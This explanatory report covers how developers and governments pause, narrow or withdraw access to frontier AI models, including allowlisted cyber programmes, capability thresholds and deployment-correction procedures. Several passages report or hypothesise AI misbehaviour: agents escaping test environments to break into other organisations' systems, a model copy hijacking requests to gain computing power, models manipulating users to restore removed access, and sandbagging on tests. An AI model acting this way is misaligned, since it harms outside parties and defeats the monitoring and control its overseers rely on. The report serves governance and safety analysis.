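# Reducing the Standing Deployment of Frontier AI Systems: Pausing and Narrowing Access, Alone or by Agreement

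## What standing deployment is and why anyone would reduce it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models and normally keep them running at all hours for anyone with an account. Standing deployment is the continuous availability of a model to its users, such as customers or the company's own engineers, without a new decision for each use. A developer or a government reduces it by pausing, narrowing or ending that availability.

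"Standing deployment" is a plain label, not an established legal term. Lawmakers use other terms and do not always agree on what they cover. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. According to Apollo Research's summary of the report (2025), some frameworks use "placing on the market" for supply to outsiders and "putting into service" for use within the company. So a rule about "deployment" may or may not cover a model that only its developer's staff can use.

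### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights. Training builds or changes a model, and inference runs the finished model for its users. Both need computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

To serve a model, the developer copies its weights onto groups of chips in data centres. A user's request goes to one of those groups, which computes the answer and sends it back. Because the user never holds the weights, the developer can restrict access later by refusing further requests. It cannot restrict access this way to a model whose weights it has published, because anyone with a copy can run it.

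Once a model exists, its developer has a strong commercial reason to keep it running. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run. Each additional customer costs little to serve and helps pay for the training.

Some customers use frontier models through an app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Others use an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. Cloud companies also resell this kind of access to their own clients. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that most of the company's revenue came through its API or from firms that build its models into their own products (Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*). Switching off an Anthropic model would therefore also affect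 people who use other firms' products and may not know that those products rely on Anthropic.

Agents account for a growing share of use. An agent is a model inside a program that carries out the model's commands, such as running code, opening a web page or sending a message. The program returns each result to the model, which then writes the next command. How much an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions as well as on the model, so a developer can keep a model in service but take away some of its tools.

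Everything so far applies to external deployment, which is access for customers, partners or the public. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and software agents, whether or not the company has released it. Stix and colleagues define it more narrowly, as availability only to the developing organisation. Internal deployment usually comes before external deployment. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it. A company that decides not to release a model may still use it heavily.

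### Holds, suspensions, withdrawals and narrowing

A hold is a decision not to release a model, or not to widen its use. No one loses access they already had. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts one from the summer of 2022, when Anthropic finished its first Claude and kept it back for safety testing. A company can also apply a hold internally, by having most staff wait while a small group tests the model.

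A suspension temporarily ends access that users already had, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. A withdrawal is a lasting end to that access. Developers routinely withdraw old versions of their models, and a withdrawal on safety grounds would look much the same to customers, except that they would get less notice.

Narrowing keeps a model in service but limits who can use it, what they can use it for, which tools it has or how much it is used. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports one case, Anthropic's refusal to serve firms controlled by the People's Republic of China. Tiered access is a more elaborate kind of narrowing that gives groups of users different capabilities of the same model depending on vetting. For example, a vetted security company might be allowed to search for software flaws with a model that refuses the same request from the public.

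Restricting a model can be more disruptive once people depend on it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that governments should have releases "blocked or reversed" when models fail high safety standards, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Blocking a release imposes a hold, which disappoints people who have not yet built anything on the model. Reversing a release means a suspension or a withdrawal, which can break working products.

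These steps are different from a pause in training, although news reports easily confuse the two. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, discusses both. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as the Associated Press explained in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Separately, it had paused the general release of some new models that already existed. Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six-week delay to the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two, which is the better reading of Amodei's essay.

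The training delay took nothing away from any customer. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic had released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. A restriction on use, by contrast, need not stop a developer from training its next model, and may even free some chips for that training.

Delaying the use of new models may slow AI development more than delaying their training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. If the company instead waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, throughout the period in which AI speeds its own development,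 the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the wait recurs with every model, while the training delay happens once. Lifland also thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low, and all such forecasts are very uncertain.

Training and deployment are hard to separate in one case, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. Much of this training consists of running the model, often as an agent with tools. It uses the same kinds of chips as heavy internal use, and in both an agent may access something it should not. A rule that restricts only one of them will be hard to apply.

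### Four reasons for a reduction

Misuse by customers is the most familiar reason. Amodei's examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he argues that the danger depends on which safeguards a developer installs and how it tests them. One such safeguard is a misuse classifier, a program that screens exchanges between user and model for dangerous requests. According to the passage Johnson quotes, Anthropic paused its general releases in 2026 because its classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required. Such a hold has a fairly clear end, when the classifiers are good enough. A full hold also has a safety drawback, because it denies defenders systems that Amodei himself counts among the best tools for defence, which is an argument for tiered access wherever the developer can vet its users.

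Agents can do harm even without a malicious customer. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Johnson describes these as escapes from internal testing environments, so turning customers away would not have prevented them. The useful restrictions here are on tools, permissions and internal use. Stix and colleagues had argued in 2025 that internal systems might run with weaker safeguards than public ones, and with permission to read, write and execute code across the company, perhaps even on their own weights or oversight mechanisms. They called this speculative because companies published almost nothing on the subject. The incidents do not confirm all of these concerns, but they show that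 a model can cause damage outside the company before anyone has bought access to it.

Theft of a model's weights defeats most other restrictions at once, because the thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks, and nobody can recall the copy. Every additional data centre that serves a model holds another copy to protect. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in 2026 Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Holding back a public release gives only limited protection, because the weights are still on servers that staff can reach. Delaying training helps for a while, because there are no weights to steal until the model is trained. Anthropic gave the protection of weights as one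 of its reasons for delaying its next model to January.

The remaining reason is recursive self-improvement, the use of new models to build their successors. In the loop Apollo Research describes, a company uses its models for AI research, the research produces a more capable model, and that model takes over the work. Humans may understand less of each round. Amodei treats this as a spectrum, from AI writing code that filters data to AI building its successors without any human involvement, which he says it cannot yet do. But there is evidence of movement along the spectrum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reports that METR's researchers believed help from AI accounted for much of the difference.

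A waiting period is the restriction that fits this worry. Amodei wants a law that would keep a significantly more capable model out of capability research for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. It exempts safety, security and alignment work (getting a model to act as people intend) once it has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic's rule, as Mathur describes it, doesn't prevent the company from selling the model during the wait, so customers might notice no change.

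Stix and colleagues expect that companies may also cut back external deployment for competitive gain, to deny rivals the use of their best models while their own researchers keep using them. Development inside the company would then speed up while release was on hold, and outsiders would find it hard to tell such a hold from one made out of caution.

### Acting alone and acting together

A reduction is unilateral if one party makes it without waiting for anyone else, bilateral if two parties agree on it, and multilateral if three or more do. The parties to a bilateral agreement may be two companies, two states, or a company and a government. Which term applies depends on who counts as a party. If Congress made every American developer observe a 60-day waiting period, the law would bind several rival companies at once, but it would still be a unilateral act by the United States, and China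 could ignore it.

Amodei's plan from September 2026 has steps at more than one of these levels. The first step is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China. The November essay also proposes legislation, including a power to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A threshold is a measured level at which a developer or regulator has said a restriction must begin.

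Neither Amodei nor Lifland thinks that one company's restraint is enough, but they disagree about whether one country's might be. Amodei holds that voluntary commitments are insufficient because a single company that ignores the standard can endanger the public, but he also thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is a discouraging precedent for acting alone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME judged that holding Claude back had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars while the race began anyway. But this is one case about starting a race, and it is weak evidence on other questions, such as whether a company can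 protect its own weights by serving a model from fewer places.

The practical questions are therefore which reductions work when one developer makes them alone, which need rivals or other governments to join, and how anyone would know that a promised reduction had taken place. Answering the last question requires verification, meaning checks that give one party confidence that another is keeping to a rule. The first check is easy for a public product, since customers can see that it has stopped answering, but internal use is much harder to check. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The same objection applies to a 14-day limit on what the company's own researchers do with a model. Published reports can only partly address this objection, because Anthropic still chooses what they include and omit.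 Amodei conceded this in September, in a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

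## The ways to narrow or switch off access to a model

A developer that controls access to its model can restrict it in many ways without switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the options into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on what it can do, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. These measures are meant for cases where tests before release miss a danger, or where a danger appears later because someone finds a way to make the released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

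### From blocking one user to shutting a model down

The mildest step is a blocklist, which shuts out people or groups that have misused the model or seem likely to. It fails when a blocked person signs up again under another name, and it is hard to apply to people who reach the model through another firm's app. An allowlist admits only users the developer has approved. In an emergency, it lets the developer keep serving users such as an ambulance service or a power company while cutting off everyone else. But it shuts out honest users who cannot pass the vetting, and an attacker can get around it by taking over an approved account. Both measures target malicious users, and neither does much about an AI agent that misbehaves while working for an honest customer.

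Frequency limits cap the number of prompts (requests to the model), tool calls, users or applications. They reduce harms that depend on speed or scale, such as mass-produced disinformation. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, which makes autonomous agents practical because they no longer stall a few minutes into each hour. A political opposition group then uses these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, so people with harmless agents lose them too. A cap is nearly useless against harms that require only one good answer, such as the design of a pathogen, and an attacker can evade it by using many accounts.

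Capability restrictions change what the model will do. A developer can shorten the context window (how much text the model can consider at once), stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes), or filter out answers that look like malware or viral genomes. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, although the model keeps the underlying skill. These measures work best when the danger has a recognisable subject. They fail when attackers disguise their requests, and they hinder honest users most in fields where attack and defence look alike. In August 2026, many people defending computer systems were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

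A refusal can come from the model itself or from a filter around it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with the filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. On these requests, the filters added almost nothing to the model's own refusals. But OpenAI chose advanced requests for this test, and the filters may matter more in everyday defensive work.

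A developer can ban uses of its model where an error or a sudden loss of service could do serious harm. The paper's example is self-driving cars. The developer can also offer narrower models built for one job, or remove tools such as web browsing. A ban makes accidents less likely and leaves fewer customers whom a later shutdown would endanger, but the customers it excludes lose a product that might have helped them. It is also hard to enforce, because the developer has to know who its customers are and what they are doing. Removing a tool is easier to enforce if the developer runs the tool. A customer who runs the agent program on their own machines may be able to get around the removal by having the program act on the model's plain text.

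Shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, or destroying the model. The developer may also promise not to bring the model back until an independent reviewer approves. Shutdown suits dangers that the developer cannot locate, or that arise even when approved customers use the model properly. All users lose the model, including those who use it for defence. Shutdown may also come too late, for instance if a user has already circulated a pathogen design, and it leaves rivals' models in service.

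### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer serves 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, 200,000 of which have tools for acting on the internet. It could halve the number of sessions, remove the internet tools, or admit only vetted users, who account for 600,000 of the sessions, including 150,000 of the 200,000 with internet tools.

Suppose also that the model causes three kinds of harm. In one of every 50,000 sessions with internet tools, the agent breaks into someone else's computer system without being asked. In 100 sessions a day, a malicious user obtains dangerous written instructions. This requires no tools, and vetting would exclude 95 of these sessions. One in every 1,000 sessions, with or without tools, produces code with an unnoticed security hole. All of these numbers are invented.

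| Per day (invented numbers) | No change | Halve the volume | Remove internet tools | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Sessions with internet tools | 200,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| Break-ins by agents | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Malicious users who get instructions | 100 | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| Sessions that produce unsafe code | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |

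Removing the tools works best against break-ins, vetting against malicious users, and halving the volume against unsafe code. Removing the tools also keeps every session running, although some of the 200,000 sessions that had tools may be useless without them.

The result for halving depends on how the developer reduces access. If it turned away half of all sessions at random, 50 malicious users would succeed on the first day and the others could try again on the second. If it capped each customer's sessions, a malicious user who needed only one would be barely affected, and the figure could stay near 100. The table also treats every incident in a row as equally bad, which is unrealistic. The five malicious users who pass vetting might be the most skilled of the hundred.

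A developer can restrict a model's tools without removing them completely. In another Apollo Research report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) consider how to prevent a loss of control over AI systems. They focus on the setting in which a model works, the resources it can reach and the permissions it has, because researchers understand models' capabilities and tendencies poorly. They recommend asking whether a task needs a given resource, and then granting only the permissions the task requires. For example, an agent might keep its web search but lose the ability to log in to other people's systems. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into restoring access the developer had removed.

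### Preparing a restriction and carrying it out

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage procedure from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Much of the work is in preparation, when the developer lists the ways its model could cause a catastrophe, decides what would trigger a restriction, and writes down who may order one. O'Brien and colleagues don't specify how to divide this authority, but they mention the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop it. Some responses have to be automatic, since a filter that needs a manager's approval will not stop a pathogen design from reaching the user.

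Preparation also includes arranging fallbacks for customers to use if the model becomes unavailable, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The paper recommends that developers agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance and write the requirement into their contracts. It also concedes that in some areas, such as the decision to launch nuclear weapons, keeping AI models out may be safer than relying on a fallback.

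The developer monitors the model after release by continuing to test it, screening requests and answers, and collecting reports from users, journalists and outside researchers. If the alarms are too sensitive, staff learn to ignore them or the company pulls the model needlessly. The paper therefore suggests a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. Attackers may still escape notice by spreading their actions over a long period.

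Another of the paper's scenarios shows that an alarm based on complaints can respond slowly, which makes it a poor safeguard for a model that mostly serves other software. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers are irrelevant to what users asked, because one copy of the model is hijacking requests to other copies to get more computing power. The share rises to about 30% over the next hour. Only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, and software consumes the rest. A temporary shutdown starts automatically when 3% of all answers are marked unsatisfactory. Even if every person who sees an irrelevant answer reports it, the reported share is about 1.5% in the first hour and reaches 3% only when about 30% of all answers are irrelevant.

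In the execution stage of the story, the automatic shutdown spares a small group of essential users, whose requests help the security team work out what is happening. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the team orders a full shutdown alone, as the response plan allows. In general, a developer begins this stage by warning the authorities, and other developers if their models may have the same fault. It then contains the harm, for instance by closing an account, and looks for a lasting repair, which may require changing the model and take much longer. Meanwhile, it moves safety-critical customers to their fallbacks.

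Follow-up covers returning the repaired model to service, compensating customers, and investigating why nobody caught the problem earlier. The paper recommends extensive testing before a model comes back, ideally involving outsiders. In the scenario, the company also refuses to bring back older models until it knows whether they behave the same way. Finding a safe fallback is a serious difficulty in general, because the obvious substitute for a faulty model is a closely related one that may have the same fault.

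### Glasswing, Daybreak and Gemini 4 Argon

In 2026 three developers used allowlists for models that are good at finding software flaws, a skill that helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in early April. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, so that they could repair important software before comparable models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and was soon planning to admit British financial institutions, as The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* reported.

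Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, so the wider programme still reached only a tiny share of them. Anthropic planned to admit many more for specific defensive tasks through a Cyber Verification Program. It also wanted to release models of this class to everyone, but only with stronger safeguards against misuse, which to its knowledge no developer had yet built.

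OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since 10 August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models without the surrounding filters. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people whose authorised work includes developing exploits. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors use, restricts what the models may be used for and requires legal attestations. From 1 September it also required individual account holders to use hardware security keys.

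Daybreak has widened considerably. On the day it introduced the tiers, OpenAI also announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it was bringing its cyber models into other security firms' products. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). By November its cyber models had reached NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and a Ukrainian ministry, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

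OpenAI still gives its newest capabilities to a smaller group first. It says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but only a limited number of Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber in early November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Riley writes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. Later in November, OpenAI released a tool whose agents test web applications for weaknesses, again through an early-access programme, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

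Google's restriction was much shorter. On 30 September it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The model went first to organisations in the Fairwind Program. Google vets these organisations, gives access only to approved teams within them and forbids them to resell or share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. They received the model without its cyber guardrails, and Google planned to use their feedback to refine its safeguards. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon by then, Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reported.

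About two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers and businesses through its paid API, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Subscribers to two paid plans also got it in the Gemini app, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, but free users did not. Paying customers are easier to identify, as O'Brien and colleagues note, so serving them first has some safety value, though Google also had an obvious commercial reason to do it. Google kept Fairwind as a separate tier for vetted defenders and planned to admit hundreds of new partners, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

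All three companies gave people access in stages, and none of these programmes took away a model that users already relied on. The programmes show that a developer can vet hundreds of organisations or thousands of people, but they are weak evidence that it could withdraw a popular model.

### Why a running model is hard to withdraw

Service contracts can be an obstacle because they may guarantee minimum uptime or a deadline for fixing faults, with refunds if the developer falls short. O'Brien and colleagues worry that such terms could pressure a company into restoring a dangerous model, and they advise developers to exempt exceptional cases. An exemption would protect the developer from some claims, but it wouldn't keep the customer's product running.

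Customers whose products break may move to a competitor and stay there. In some industries, people could die if access is interrupted. A fallback model helps only if the customer's product can use it. A product built around very long documents, for example, will fail on them if the substitute has a shorter context window. Some customers will not have prepared a fallback, even if their contracts require one. These risks grow as more firms adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. They apply to Daybreak too, since defenders might lose a cyber model during an attack if OpenAI had to switch it off after other security firms had built it into their products.

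Cloud companies can also make access harder to restrict. If a cloud company only forwards requests to the developer, the developer can refuse them. If it holds the weights and runs the model itself, the developer needs its cooperation, and O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require this in advance. Some users may also be attached to a particular model and reject a substitute that does the same work. This is less serious than a broken hospital system, but it adds to the complaints a company should expect.

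Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products had time to become dependent on either, and they fear companies will hesitate longer to withdraw models that many products depend on. OpenAI has also blocked users in Italy and withdrawn an inaccurate tool for classifying text. These early cases show that withdrawing a model is technically easy, but they are little guide to how disruptive it would be to withdraw one that many businesses use every day. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 under a government order in 2026 is a closer comparison.

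### Why nobody can recall published weights

All of these restrictions depend on the developer's power to refuse requests, which it gives up by publishing the weights. Deleting the weights from a website stops new downloads there, but anyone with a copy can still share it, run it without the developer's filters, or retrain the model to refuse less. A licence may forbid this, but the developer would have to find the offender and take legal action. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

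Cloud companies retain some control, because most large-scale use of AI models, including open ones, runs on their machines. A cloud company could shut down a harmful service built on an open model once investigators had traced the harm to the customer responsible, but it could not stop a person from running a few copies on their own hardware.

Open models also make restrictions on closed models less useful over time. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. This complaint is strongest when the open model is nearly as capable as the restricted one. When the restricted model is well ahead, keeping it from attackers gives defenders time to repair their software. That time may be short, since Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies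 would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. Defenders also have to finish the repairs in that time, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

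## What would start a restriction and what would end it

If a developer waits until something goes wrong to decide when to narrow access to its model, it will have to decide while customers are pressing for the model to stay in service. A trigger chosen in advance needs five parts: a quantity to measure, a level at which the restriction begins, someone who decides whether the model has reached that level, an action that follows, and a condition for ending the restriction.

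In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, a program automatically triggers a shutdown when unsatisfactory answers reach 3%. This shutdown has the first four. The condition for resuming is vaguer, because it depends on the company's investigation and tests. Real proposals often have the same weakness, since a company can detect a danger without knowing what evidence would show the danger has passed.

An incident can also start a restriction without any threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave two reasons for the company's growing concern. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the highest level of cyber capability that OpenAI defines. An incident is strong evidence of a problem, but it comes after the harm,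 so companies use capability thresholds to act earlier.

### Capability levels in company frameworks

A capability threshold is a model ability that would make severe harm more likely. The company tests for that ability and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

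Some promises are also firmer than others. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Amazon promised to apply appropriate safeguards. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. The policies also cover different risks. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but only half of the 12 policies cover all three. Meta's list had no category for AI research, so a model that automated such research would not have crossed any of Meta's thresholds.

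Part of METR's December 2025 comparison is out of date because it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that with version 3.0 in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The count of eight companies with conditions for halting development may therefore be one too high.

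Lawmakers have begun to require thresholds but mostly let companies set the levels. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one their model has not yet reached, so they should always have a next tier defined.

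OpenAI has applied the highest of its levels to a real model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, defines the levels. OpenAI used the same definitions for Astra in August 2026, but they may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting the document.

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while a "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

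OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. The model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have strong security controls during development, strong safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment.

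The internal requirement is stricter than the rules for biology, where High triggers security controls, and misuse safeguards before external deployment, but no separate condition for internal use. OpenAI explains that a model with strong cyber skills that could also act independently for long periods might get past the monitoring and isolation the company relies on to manage every other risk. But the requirement gives no figure for "large-scale". A small team could use a High model before the misalignment safeguards were ready, and OpenAI would have to judge when the team had become too large.

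OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule applies even before internal use and even if the company never intends to release the model.

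Read literally, the framework ends the halt once OpenAI has written down a standard. But elsewhere it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a written standard alone should not be enough. OpenAI also chooses the standard and judges whether it has been met. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

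OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber offence partly by its effects, such as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious attackers. The description in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is easier to test before release, because it concerns what the model can do and doesn't depend on how many attackers use it.

### How "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. Although it did not claim that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, it paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an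 agent, including in training and testing.

A company that restricts a model only after proving it dangerous will keep it in use while the evidence is uncertain, whereas a company that restricts a model until it can rule the danger out will hold it back. The second rule suits capability tests better, because one successful attack on a hardened system proves that the model has the capability, while repeated failures may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools. A model might also perform below its ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's framework allows the company to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

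OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September, after more tests, according to its *Path to Astra*. This was 25 days after the first announcement. If OpenAI had waited for the designation, the activities it paused in August might have continued under the older controls for more than three weeks.

The rule may lead developers to restrict models that pose little danger, because they can rule out less and less as models outgrow the available tests. The phrase also specifies no probability. A company could truthfully use it whether it thinks the chance that a model is Critical is 2% or 60%, which leaves the company a good deal of freedom over when to act.

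OpenAI also had some freedom over what to do. The framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level, but in August the company paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls, which it said would let development continue safely. Perhaps the full halt did not yet apply because OpenAI had not designated the model Critical, or perhaps OpenAI regarded the new controls as the missing standard. An outsider can't tell from the announcement which is right.

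### A limit based on log-perplexity

Capability thresholds work only for abilities that someone has thought to test. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that AI progress comes mainly from training better predictors of data, and that developers should compare their models by how well they predict.

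A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take text the model has not seen in training and look up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

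A lower score is better, and zero would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. The measure is also called cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is e raised to this number.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's published scores and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The middle column below converts each score into a typical probability (the geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

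| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Recent models, major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name |

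Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He also wants shared norms for testing these models by the time anyone first uses them. The limits mainly apply to training, but they are also relevant to deployment because a developer can take these measurements before it gives anyone access.

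Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date, PYMNTS notes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to Reuters. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that neither the post nor TechCrunch's coverage mentions any other developer agreeing to it.

A shared limit on score per token can restrict the wrong model, because models may use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose lower scores mean better prediction, and one model scores 0.8 per token with tokens that average 4 bytes of text, while another scores 0.7 with tokens that average 3 bytes. Per byte, the first model scores 0.20 and the second about 0.23, so the first is the better predictor. Yet a rule against scoring below 0.75 per token would restrict only the second.

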